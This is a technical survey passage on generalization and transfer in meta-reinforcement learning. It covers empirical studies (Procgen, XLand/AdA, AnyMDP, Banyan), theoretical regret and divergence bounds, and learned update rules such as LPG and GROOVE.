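*A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2020) measured the overfitting gap for RL² on two games from Procgen, a suite that can generate any number of levels. In a modified version of Coinrun, the agent must find a coin at the far left or far right of the level without dying. In Heist, it collects keys, unlocks doors and reaches a gem. The agent sees only a small area around itself and plays each level twice, so what it finds in the first episode can help it in the second.

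One study trained agents on sets of 10 to 100,000 levels and compared their scores on training levels and unseen levels. At the benchmark's recommended sizes of 200 levels for the easy versions and 500 for the regular ones, the gap between the two scores was large, and closing it took about 10,000 levels. The gap was smaller in Heist, but only because the agent also did poorly on its training levels. With 100,000 training levels, the agent searched an unseen level in the first episode and went straight to the target in the second. This behaviour appeared only with enough training levels, which suggests that variety changed what the agent learned as well as how well it scored.

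Training on many levels was not always enough. Alver and Precup also trained agents on 100,000 easy levels and tested them on levels of mixed difficulty. This could work in Heist but not in Coinrun, where the agent needed mixed levels in training too. They attribute the difference to the danger of exploring in Coinrun, where an agent may die before learning anything useful for its second episode, whereas a Heist agent can explore safely. Training only on hard levels could prevent learning altogether.

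### Fine-tuning against meta-RL

Two years later, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, asked whether meta-training was worth its complexity. Their alternative was multi-task pretraining. One ordinary policy trains on all the tasks together and then continues with the same algorithm on the new task. They compared it with RL², PEARL and Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. Reptile takes several gradient steps on one task, from weights $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and then moves the starting weights part of the way there:

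$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\theta' - \theta).$$

The first comparison used the original Coinrun. Agents trained for 100 million steps and then had 2 million steps on each of 20 new levels. The fine-tuned multi-task policy learned fastest and reached the highest reward, regardless of the number of training levels. Reptile improved less, and RL² did not improve. The table gives average rewards on the training levels.

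| Method | 100 levels | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task | 9.7 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Reptile | 9.5 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| RL² | 4.7 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

With 10,000 levels, RL² did as well in training as the multi-task policy, so poor training does not explain why it failed to adapt. The choice of game might explain it, because the original Coinrun requires no exploration and so leaves an agent little to discover in one episode and use in the next. Alver and Precup modified the game for this reason. Mandi and colleagues cite the earlier study as consistent with their result, but RL² did adapt in that study once it had enough levels.

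The second comparison used RLBench, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm with camera input and sparse rewards. Mandi and colleagues trained each agent on ten tasks, with five demonstrations of each, and tested it on an eleventh, repeating this for five different held-out tasks. When the agents received no demonstration of the new task, fine-tuning did as well as Reptile and significantly better than PEARL or training from scratch. The multi-task policy had a success rate of about 65% on the training tasks. On the new tasks, before any practice, it succeeded on 63% of attempts at pushing a button, 36% at picking up a cup, 3% at turning on a lamp, and none at lifting a block or taking the lid off a saucepan.

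PEARL started at the same level as the other pretrained agents but did not improve. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the training tasks looked so different that the agent could recognise each one from a single camera image, so it had no reason to learn to summarise its experience. This would be a form of task-level overfitting. PEARL did adapt in a simpler test, where they trained it on buttons of ten colours and tested it on five others.

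In the third comparison, agents trained on up to ten Atari games and then had 100,000 steps to adapt to each of five others, including Pong and Ms Pacman. Overall, agents trained from scratch were competitive with every pretrained agent. Mandi and colleagues think the games differ too much in appearance and control for much to carry over. Pretraining was also short, at 1 million steps.

These results are weaker evidence against meta-training than they first appear, because RL² and PEARL adapted with fixed weights while Reptile and the multi-task policy used gradient updates. When Mandi and colleagues fine-tuned PEARL on three of the Atari games, it did about as well as the other two. This agrees with Xiong and colleagues' earlier finding that gradient updates help context-based agents recover on unfamiliar tasks. Comparing Reptile with the multi-task policy is fairer, because both used gradient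 updates. The multi-task policy did better on Coinrun and about as well elsewhere, but Reptile had learned the larger sets of Coinrun levels less well, so it started from a weaker policy.

Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that ten training tasks may be too few for an agent to learn what adaptation requires. Later work supports their recommendation to use fine-tuning as a baseline. *Kinetix* (2024) trained a general agent on randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles, and fine-tuning this agent on difficult hand-made levels made learning significantly more efficient. Mandi and colleagues also found that agents with fixed weights failed to adapt to new tasks, but this has not held for agents with much broader training.

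### The Adaptive Agent and its billions of tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) trained an agent called AdA on a pool of 25 billion tasks. The tasks are set in XLand, a simulated 3D world from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), where each task combines a game with a physical layout and any other players. The team added production rules, which specify how objects change. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together.

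To create a single-player task, the generator first picks a goal, such as holding a black cube. It then adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to produce the objects it needs. Next, it adds up to ten distractor objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up a necessary object and make the task impossible. Finally, it hides some or all of the rules, so the agent may have to discover them by experiment. This system can produce at least $10^{40}$ different tasks.

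AdA learns in the same way as RL² but uses a transformer as its memory. In training, the agent had one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from, so an automatic curriculum keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, the difference between the reward the agent could have received and what it did receive. A new task enters the archive if its estimated regret is higher than the lowest in the archive. This curriculum did much better than choosing tasks uniformly at random.

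Large models also needed distillation, in which AdA spends its first 4 billion training steps partly imitating a smaller agent that has already been trained. A transformer with 265 million parameters did better than one with 23 million when training included this stage, but worse when it didn't.

AdA improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks, which came from the same generator as its training tasks but had new games and layouts. On 30 hand-made tasks, its score rose about as quickly as human players' scores, although the players reported lag that may have lowered theirs. Because performance was reported after different numbers of attempts, these results show that AdA learned during the test and did not just apply a robust policy. They are the clearest evidence that an agent with fixed weights can learn complex new tasks from reward within minutes.

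Increasing the pool from 200 million training tasks to 25 billion raised scores on held-out tasks, particularly for the larger of two models. The team infers that large models are especially prone to overfitting a small pool. The task counts exaggerate the increase because they multiply games by layouts. The 125-fold increase in tasks came from only a tenfold increase in games, from 50,000 to 500,000, and a 12.5-fold increase in layouts, from 4,000 to 50,000. The comparison used a single seed for each setting.

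The 1,000 generated test tasks mainly measure the overfitting gap. One of the hand-made tasks, Spacer Tool, gives some idea of the shift loss, since people could solve it but AdA could not. It requires the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

### Open task sets and random worlds

AdA took five weeks to train, and DeepMind did not release XLand. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a free grid-world version with up to 3 million sets of goals and rules. It runs fast enough to train an agent for a trillion steps, but an RL² agent trained for that long was still well short of optimal on the most varied set of tasks.

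In a separate test, Nikulin and colleagues removed some types of goal from training but kept every type of rule, then tested the agent on the missing goals. A large gap remained on every set, including the simplest. Some of this gap may be due to the agent's design. It used a recurrent network without attention, and the Adaptive Agents Team found that such networks did not adapt in XLand. *XLand-100b* provides complete learning histories for nearly 30,000 of these grid-world tasks, so researchers can also train models by imitation.

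Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, argue that many task generators vary only superficial features, such as textures or goals, and keep the same dynamics. Their generator, AnyMDP, randomises the full tables of transitions and rewards. Completely random tables mostly produce trivial tasks, so AnyMDP arranges the states in a hidden order. One step can move the agent only a limited distance along this order, and the most valuable states are at the far end, so the chance of reaching them by random play falls exponentially with distance.

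Their model, OmniRL, trained only on AnyMDP tasks, with histories of up to 512,000 steps. The actions in these histories came from seven kinds of policy, some good and some poor, but the model had to predict the best action at each step. With at least 10,000 different tasks, it began to learn new tasks instead of recognising old ones. Alver and Precup also needed about 10,000 levels, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since their video-game levels have little in common with AnyMDP's random tables.

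Wang and colleagues found that broader generalisation came with slower adaptation. An agent that expects almost anything needs more evidence to identify the right possibility than one that expects only a few. They therefore recommend judging agents that generalise broadly by their eventual performance more than by their first few episodes. *ICR-RL* (2025) notes that OmniRL also works only in discrete environments.

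### What stayed the same

All of these worlds vary some parts of a task and keep others fixed. Banyan, the last in the table, is a newer grid world where agents combine objects to make a goal object.

| World | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| XLand, as used for AdA | Layouts, goals and production rules | Physics engine, controls, first-person images, four shapes and three colours |
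| XLand-MiniGrid | Goals, rules and object positions | Six actions and a symbolic view of nearby cells |
| AnyMDP | Transitions and rewards | Numbered actions and fully visible, numbered states |
| Kinetix | Arrangements of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters | Two-dimensional physics and one goal: make green touch blue but not red |
| Banyan | Layouts, objects and the order of sub-goals | Effects of combining objects, eight actions and a full view of the grid |

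AdA also receives a description of its goal and earns reward whenever that goal is satisfied, so it has to discover the rules of the world but never has to infer an unknown reward function. Its results therefore provide little evidence about the failure of ordinary meta-RL to adapt to new rewards in the walker experiment. Only Kinetix varies the body the agent controls, giving each task its own arrangement of motors and thrusters. None of these training programmes switches between kinds of observation, such as camera images and symbolic descriptions.

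### Whether more variety is enough

The argument for broad training is that a varied enough set of tasks will include one similar to any task the agent meets later. Whether this holds depends on how much each increase in variety helps, and on whether training on tasks that vary in one way prepares an agent for tasks that are new in a different way.

Training on more varied tasks improves transfer, but the size of the gain differs between studies. A larger task pool helped AdA, and RL² needed thousands of levels before it stopped overfitting. *Forge* (2026) found a much smaller effect in language models. Training on ten kinds of optimisation problem instead of three raised the average score on out-of-distribution tests from 53.0 to 53.6, although there was less data for each kind. More variety also makes the training tasks harder to master. In Mandi and colleagues' Coinrun experiments, the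 multi-task policy's reward on its own training levels fell from 9.7 to 7.5 as the number of levels grew.

Too much variety can even slow later learning. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, designed Banyan to control three kinds of variety separately: the layout, the objects, and the structure of the recipe for the goal object. Their agents kept updating their weights as training moved from one set of tasks to the next. The measure of transfer was the change in success rate at each switch:

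$$\Delta_i = S_{\text{start}}(d_i) - S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1}),$$

where $d_i$ is the $i$-th set of tasks. More variety of any kind brought this change close to zero, so agents began each new set at almost the level they had reached on the old one.

Over a sequence of ten sets, however, moderate variety gave the best final result. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures in each set, the success rate at the end of a set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it was only 0.81 on the tenth, although those agents' success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 without further practice on it. Seth and colleagues conclude that the agents kept refining what all the sets had in common at the expense of learning what was specific to the new one. Larger networks, a transformer and three methods designed for continual learning did not remove the effect, which also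 appeared in Kinetix. This complicates the proposal to train broadly first and then rely on gradient updates for unfamiliar tasks.

There is even weaker evidence that varying one aspect of the training tasks helps agents generalise to changes in another. Training on easy Coinrun levels did not prepare agents for harder ones, however many easy levels they saw, and training on varied rules in XLand-MiniGrid did not prepare them for new types of goal. In ColorGrid, RL² needed many environments as well as many rewards to generalise. Banyan could be used to test this kind of transfer directly, but in the single-switch experiments the new tasks always differed in the same respect that had varied in training.

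Some results suggest that transfer can extend beyond the training tasks. The Kinetix agent solved hand-made levels after training only on random ones, but it did so without practice, so this could be robustness rather than learning. AdA used demonstrations in its first attempt at a task, although it had never received demonstrations in training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that diverse tasks can enable generalisation to regions where the training distribution has zero density.

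Designers can broaden training to cover missing kinds of task, but only those they anticipate and can simulate. AdA, for example, might well solve Spacer Tool if its generator often produced tasks that required tools. Adding such tasks moves the test task inside the training distribution, which turns shift loss into an overfitting gap. Sampling is also inefficient for some kinds of novelty, such as shuffled sensors, which the symmetric network of Kirsch and colleagues handles without training on every order.

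## What theory says about when transfer is possible

Suppose a reward lies in one of eight closed boxes. If every box is equally likely, an agent that never opens the same box twice needs 4.5 tries on average, whatever order it uses. If the reward was always in the first four boxes during training, the agent learns to open those first. It then needs 2.5 tries on average when the reward is in the first four and 6.5 when it is in the last four. The average over all eight is still 4.5, so the agent gains as much on familiar tasks as it loses on the others.

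### No free lunch

The boxes are a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems of Wolpert and Macready. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that no algorithm beats another on average across all possible tasks, so an algorithm that does better than average on some tasks must do worse on others. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a version for prediction. The proof chooses the correct answer for every input at random, so the training answers carry no information about the remaining inputs, and every learner gets half of those wrong on average.

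The No Free Lunch argument weights every possible task equally and scores learners only on what they have not yet seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that this scoring gives a learner no credit for reproducing its training data or returning to a good point it has already found.

Critics of the no-free-lunch theorem mostly dispute the equal weight it gives to every task. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure. A sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of a given length have a complexity more than 10 bits below that length. An average over all tasks is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones, which are extremely uncommon in practice. A learner that prefers simple explanations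 can do well on tasks that have structure.

This reply doesn't guarantee transfer, because "the reward is in the last four boxes" is just as simple as "the reward is in the first four". It also doesn't answer the results in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), which show, without using an average, that for every learner there is some task on which it fails and another learner succeeds.

Specialising can still make an agent only slightly worse on other tasks. The agent trained on the first four boxes needs only two more tries than average on the others, so the no-free-lunch theorems alone do not explain why the agent in the three-armed bandit never recovered.

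### When one policy suits every task

*When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (Malik, Li and Ravikumar, 2021) examines what tasks must have in common for an agent to generalise efficiently. Having similar rewards and transitions is enough only if the differences are extremely small. If the rewards of two tasks differ by at most $\xi_r$ per step and their transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$, any policy's returns on the two tasks differ by at most $T(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})$, where $T$ is the number of steps. If the maximum return is 1 and there are 100 steps, this bound is 0.02 when both differences are 0.0001. When both are 0.03, the bound is 6, which is useless because it exceeds the maximum return.

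They therefore added a further requirement, which has a weak and a strong form. Weak Proximity requires that a single policy be near-optimal for every task from the starting state, and Strong Proximity requires the same from every state.

A building with eight rooms of eight boxes shows why the difference between Weak and Strong Proximity matters. There are eight environments, each with its own number. In seven rooms, the prize is in the box with the environment's number. In the eighth room, the prize is in the same box in every environment. An agent in one environment can enter any room and find a prize within eight tries. But only one fixed choice of room and box wins in all eight environments, and any other wins in at most one. The building satisfies Weak Proximity because a policy that starts at the entrance can always go to the winning box in the eighth room. It doesn't satisfy Strong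 Proximity because an agent that starts inside one of the other seven rooms needs to know the environment's number.

The special room is easy to find among eight, but the proof uses far more rooms. It replaces the building with a binary tree of $T$ decisions, in which the first half choose the room and the second half choose the box. A trail of small rewards begins partway down each room's branch, so finding a prize in one environment takes about $2T^3$ queries in the easiest version, or 2 million when $T = 100$. But nothing narrows the choice of room, and for the same $T$ there are about $2^{49}$ rooms, or 560 trillion. Yet the environments are almost identical, since they have the same transitions and their rewards differ by at most about 0.03.

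Malik and colleagues state the lower bound as the smaller of $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ and $2^d$, up to a constant, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $T$ is the number of steps, and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ is $2^T$. Their construction seems to guarantee only about $2^{T/2}$, which is still exponential in $T$, because an agent that knows the environment's number can test each room with one query. The bound also applies to meta-RL, where an agent that solves test environments substantially faster than it could from scratch must have used exponentially many queries in training.

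Strong Proximity removes the problem if the tasks also share deterministic transitions. The agent can then build the common policy one step at a time. At each step it tries every action in $n$ sampled environments, adds an estimate of the best return available afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. The required sample is

$$n = \frac{T^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2T|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta},$$

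where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated loss of return and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. For 100 steps, two actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $n$ is about 9 million per step. This is "efficient" only by comparison with exponential growth. The guarantee also weakens by $3\alpha T$ if the shared policy is up to $\alpha$ short of optimal. With 100 steps and $\alpha = 0.01$, that term is 3, so the guarantee is empty.

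The resulting policy works without learning anything from the test task, so it is robust rather than transferable. Most problems that meta-RL researchers study have no such policy. For example, no single policy without memory can take the point agent straight to every hidden goal.

### The cost of identifying the task

When tasks call for opposite actions, an agent has to learn which one it faces. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, prove that, for some sets of tasks, any policy fixed in advance falls short of the best policy for each task by at least half the maximum return on average. The useful question is then how much reward the agent loses while it learns. Over $H$ episodes this loss, the regret, is

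$$R_H = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(V^* - V(\pi_h)\big)\Big],$$

where $V^*$ is the best possible expected return on the test task and $V(\pi_h)$ is that of the policy used in episode $h$.

*Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) assumes that meta-training has revealed all $M$ possible tasks exactly. Even then, the agent's worst-case regret grows with $\sqrt{H}$, the same rate as for an agent with no meta-training. *A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits* (2025) gives a regret lower bound of order $\sqrt{MH}$ for bandits.

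Regret can grow much more slowly, with $\log H$, if the tasks are separated, meaning that any two tasks have a state and action where their transition probabilities differ by at least $\lambda$. The agent goes to such a state, takes the action repeatedly, and eliminates the less likely task. It repeats this until one candidate remains, then follows the best policy for that task. Mutti and Tamar prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to $M$ under separation alone, and identify three structures that allow slower growth. The table gives the factor that depends on the number of tasks, leaving out constants, logarithmic terms and the factors for $\lambda$ and episode length.

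| Structure of the tasks | Factor | With 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Some state and action separate any two tasks | $M^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Tasks form $K$ clusters of up to $N$ | $K^2 + N^2$ | 2,225 for 25 clusters of 40 |
| Each test rules out about half the remaining tasks | $\log_2 M$ | About 10 |
| A few policies, $I$ in number, reveal any task | $I$ | 3 for three such policies |

An example of a revealing policy is lighting a torch before crossing unknown ground in the dark. The spread in the last column suggests that the number of training tasks matters less than whether a few well-chosen tests can distinguish them.

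A set of tasks that varies continuously, such as a range of goal positions, needs another measure of size. The covering number $C$ is the smallest number of representative tasks such that nearly all of the training distribution lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of one of them. Ye and colleagues prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{CH}$, compared with $\sqrt{SATH}$ without pretraining, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. With $S = 1{,}000$ states, $A = 4$ actions, $T = 25$ steps and $C = 10$, the bound is 100 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. But in some hard cases, even knowing the distribution exactly cuts regret by at most a factor of 16 once there are enough episodes.

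*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends this approach to tasks with safety constraints. The agent keeps one policy for each representative task and another that is safe on all of them. It starts with the safe policy, shifts gradually towards the most promising candidate, and discards that candidate if its results differ too much from the prediction. The number of samples needed grows with $C$, and Ni and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors.

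The covering number grows quickly with the number of ways tasks vary. For tasks spread uniformly over $d$ dimensions, it is of order $\epsilon^{-d}$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is 100 for two dimensions and 10 billion for ten. Ni and Kamgarpour note that training offers little benefit when the covering number is large.

These regret bounds all assume that the test task belongs to the known set or comes from the training distribution. On a task far from every representative, Ni and Kamgarpour's agent might discard all its candidates. That would be a useful warning that the task is unfamiliar, but the guarantee doesn't cover what the agent should do next.

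### Regret under a wrong prior

Simchowitz and colleagues drop that assumption. Their upper bound on the reward Thompson sampling loses by using a wrong prior grows with the square of the number of pulls, $H$, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case. When there are many more arms than pulls, running Thompson sampling with two priors separated by a small total variation distance $\varepsilon$ can give expected rewards that differ by about $H^2\varepsilon/2$. For 100 pulls and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this difference is about 0.5, and the upper bound is 2.

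Learning a prior accurately enough can take many tasks. For one family of bandits with yes-or-no payouts, a number of training tasks proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ has been shown to suffice for learning the prior to within an error of $\varepsilon$. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point over 100 pulls requires $\varepsilon = 0.00005$, so $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 400 million, which must then be multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of arms. Real losses may be far smaller, since both steps of this calculation assume the worst case.

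More practice on the test task doesn't always make up for an imperfect learned model. In the regret bound of *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), the penalty per step for an imperfect model stays constant however long the agent plays. The paper cites earlier work showing that such a penalty is in general unavoidable, because an agent that assigns a very low probability to the best action being optimal may explore it too little.

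*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the long-run behaviour of Thompson sampling when its model of two arms is wrong. The agent's beliefs may settle on one model, settle on either of two depending on chance, or never settle. Regret disappears when belief updates favour the arm with the higher reward, and persists otherwise. A wrong model can therefore be harmless, and the size of its error matters less than whether it leads the agent towards the better arm.

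In *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025), the agent uses a generic prior on the first tasks and estimates the true prior from them. It then widens the estimate as a precaution before relying on it.

### Liu's bound on out-of-distribution error

Liu takes a different approach, which applies to any meta-RL algorithm and doesn't require the agent to be Bayesian. For rewards between 0 and 1, the main bound on the generalisation error, which is the drop in average return from $n$ training tasks to the target distribution, can be written as

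$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{train}}(\theta) - J_{\text{target}}(\theta)\big] \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{2D(P\Vert Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta;\mathcal{M}_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\phi_i;\mathcal{M}_i\mid\theta)}\right].$$

$P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ is the target distribution, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(P\Vert Q)$ is the average of $\ln(P/Q)$ over training tasks, and it is zero when the distributions are identical. The mutual information $I(\theta;\mathcal{M}_{1:n})$ measures task-level overfitting, which is how much information the meta-trained parameters $\theta$ contain about the particular training tasks $\mathcal{M}_1$ to $\mathcal{M}_n$. Its contribution shrinks as training tasks are added. $I(\phi_i;\mathcal{M}_i\mid\theta)$ measures how much information the adapted policy's parameters $\phi_i$ contain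 about task $i$.

More training tasks do not reduce the divergence. The amount of data per task, $m$, appears only in Liu's bounds for supervised and offline learning, which divide the information terms by $nm$. Even in those bounds, more data does not reduce the mismatch between the distributions.

The bound quickly becomes too loose to use as the two task distributions diverge. The largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is uninformative once the bracket reaches 1, which happens at a divergence of 0.5. If goal positions follow a normal distribution, shifting its mean by one standard deviation gives this divergence. A shift a tenth as large gives a divergence of 0.005, at which the bound allows a loss of 10% of the maximum return. If the two distributions have no tasks in common, the divergence is infinite.

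The adaptation term is just as restrictive. If an agent trains on two equally likely goals and adapts perfectly, its policy reveals which goal it faced. The policy then carries $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, nats of information about each task, which makes the term about 1.18. The bound is therefore uninformative even when the training and target distributions are identical. The term grows as the agent fits its policy more closely to the task, which is the purpose of meta-RL.

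Liu's analysis is more useful for locating a shift. It splits the divergence between two environments into parts for their starting states, transitions and rewards:

$$D(P\Vert Q) \le D(\rho\Vert\rho') + (T+1)\max_{s,a}\big[D_{\text{transition}}(s,a) + D_{\text{reward}}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\rho$ and $\rho'$ are the distributions of starting states, and the other two terms compare next states and rewards after action $a$ in state $s$. A small change in transitions counts at every step, so its effect adds up. For example, if the average of a noisy next state moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the divergence is 0.005 per step, and over 100 steps the limit passes 0.5.

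### Training broadly for a narrow target

The divergence is also infinite when the target is a strict subset of the training tasks, although this should be an easy case. Liu handles it with a separate bound. Imagine drawing training tasks in pairs and flipping a coin $U_i$ to decide which member of pair $i$ the agent trains on. Let $f_i$ be the difference between the returns of the two members, counting only tasks of the target kind. The error is then at most

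$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\sqrt{2I(f_i;U_i\mid\mathcal{M}_{1:n})}}{1-\gamma}\right],$$

where $n'$ is the number of training tasks of the target kind. If the agent does equally well on both members of each pair, the returns reveal nothing about the coin and the bound is zero. One coin flip contains at most $\ln 2$ of information, so no single term can be infinite.

Liu concludes that adding unrelated tasks may not help and could make the bound worse. The formula supports the first claim more clearly than the second, because a pair with no task of the target kind always has $f_i = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum. The bound applies only to targets inside the training distribution.

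### What experimenters can check

Few of these assumptions hold in a typical out-of-distribution test, but researchers can check several of them before training an agent.

| Result | What it assumes | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| No-free-lunch average | All possible tasks have equal weight | None needed, since benchmarks never sample tasks this way |
| Malik and colleagues, positive result | One policy is near-optimal from every state, and tasks share deterministic transitions | Run the specialist for one task from many states of another |
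| Mutti and Tamar | The agent knows every task, and the tasks are separated | Compare transition tables pair by pair in a small simulator |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | The test task comes from the training distribution | Count how many sampled tasks lie more than $\epsilon$ apart |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | The two priors are close | Calculate the distance, which is 1 if the ranges don't overlap |
| Liu, main bound | The divergence is finite and small | Calculate it from the two distributions; the information terms are hard to estimate for a large network |

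In the navigation problem with wind, training leaves out the quadrant that contains the test goals. The total variation distance between the training and test distributions is therefore 1, its maximum, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. These values are the same for every agent, so bounds that depend only on the distance between distributions cannot explain why MetaBFM outperforms ordinary meta-RL on this problem.

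Testing specialists on each other's tasks is probably the most informative of these checks, and it needs no meta-training. If a walker trained on one surface does well on the others, a single robust policy may be enough, so a high score on a new surface is weak evidence of learning. If the specialists fail on each other's tasks, as they would with hidden goals, an agent can succeed only by using what it observes during the test.

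## Transferring the learning rule instead of the behaviour

Hand-written reinforcement learning algorithms work on tasks that their designers never considered, because they specify only how an agent learns. The same policy gradient algorithm can train a robot to walk or a program to play Pong. Learned update rules work the same way. Each new agent starts with random weights, so behaviour learned on earlier tasks can't interfere, but the agent has to learn its task from the beginning.

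### Why the format of the task doesn't matter

The agent's network handles the format of the task, and the rule receives only rewards, the probability of the chosen action and the agent's predictions. The rule therefore treats a step left in a maze and a shot in Space Invaders the same way if these quantities are equal.

The rule's output doesn't depend on the format either. Suppose a simple agent stores a score for every action and turns the scores into probabilities, and the rule returns 2 for the chosen action, meaning that the agent should choose it more often. With a learning rate of 0.1, that action's score rises by $0.1 \times 2 \times (1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability, and the score of every other action falls by 0.2 times that other action's probability. With four equally likely actions, the chosen action's score rises by 0.15 and the others fall by 0.05 each. With 18 equally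 likely actions, it rises by about 0.19 and the others fall by about 0.01 each. In both cases, the rule supplies one number and backpropagation computes the weight changes. The symmetric network of Kirsch and colleagues gains similar flexibility by sharing parameters among its connections.

### One update of Learned Policy Gradient

Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), from *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, requires each agent to output a prediction vector $y(s)$ as well as a policy. The vector has 30 numbers between 0 and 1, and nobody specifies what they should predict. Each update has three steps:

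1. The agent acts for 20 steps in each of 64 copies of its environment.
2. The rule processes each 20-step stretch and returns two targets for every step.
3. The agent changes its weights to move towards those targets.

For step $t$, the rule receives

$$x_t = \big[\, r_t,\; d_t,\; \gamma,\; \pi(a_t \mid s_t),\; y(s_t),\; y(s_{t+1}) \,\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $d_t$ marks the end of an episode and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The rule is a recurrent network that runs through the stretch backwards, so its output for each step can depend on what happened afterwards. It returns a number $\hat\pi$ for the chosen action and a target vector $\hat y$ for the prediction. The agent's weights $\theta$ then change in the direction

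$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat\pi \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D(y_\theta(s) \,\Vert\, \hat y)\big].$$

The first term makes the action more likely if $\hat\pi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term, weighted by $\alpha_y$, reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and its target.

LPG needs the predictions because training episodes can last up to 2,000 steps, while the rule processes only 20 at a time. Hand-written algorithms handle this by learning a value function, which estimates the future reward from each state, and using the value of the last state in a stretch in place of all later rewards. LPG had to learn its own substitute, and its predictions came to resemble a value function. A small network could recover the true values from them almost as accurately as from a standard method's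 estimates. A version of LPG that used an ordinary value function did much worse on the training environments.

The outer loop trained 960 agents at once, each in its own environment. After every five updates, it measured the agents' returns $G$ and changed the rule's parameters $\eta$ to raise them:

$$\Delta\eta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\eta \log \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s)\, G\big].$$

The updated weights $\theta'$ depend on $\eta$ through those five updates, so the calculation differentiates through all of them. Agents trained for 1 to 30 million steps before new ones replaced them, and meta-training used about 10 billion steps in total.

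### From grid worlds to Atari

The researchers trained the LPG update rule on 15 toy environments. Ten were grid worlds with objects to collect, and five were chains of states in which the first action decided the reward at the end. They then used the rule to train agents on 57 Atari games, and the agents beat human scores on 14. This was a striking result in 2020 for a complete update rule learned from toy problems. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard hand-written algorithm, was stronger overall, although LPG beat it on a few games.

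The Atari games were not entirely unseen, because the researchers chose the rule and its settings based on how well they performed on two of the games, Breakout and Boxing. An automatic procedure also selected settings such as the learning rate for each environment during meta-training, but a person has to choose them for a new environment.

LPG's performance on Atari improved as the researchers added training environments, but they were also adding new kinds of environment. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of number and kind separately. They trained LPG on random grid worlds and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Training on more grid worlds gave significantly better results, but five hand-designed ones that emphasised chance and delayed rewards were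 more useful than 64 random ones.

Their method, GROOVE, finds useful environments automatically. When an agent trained by the learned rule reaches the end of its lifetime, GROOVE compares its return with that of an agent trained by A2C on the same level $\phi$:

$$\text{Regret}(\eta, \phi) = V_\phi(\text{A2C}) - V_\phi(\eta).$$

Each $V$ is the expected return at the end of training. If the A2C agent earns 8 and the agent trained with the learned rule earns 5, the regret is 3, so the level is learnable and the rule can still improve on it. In an impossible maze, both agents earn nothing and the regret is zero. GROOVE stores up to 4,000 high-regret levels and draws about half of its new training tasks from them.

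Measuring regret against the best possible policy gave worse results on all four MinAtar games. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this measure does not account for training time and so favours artificially difficult levels.

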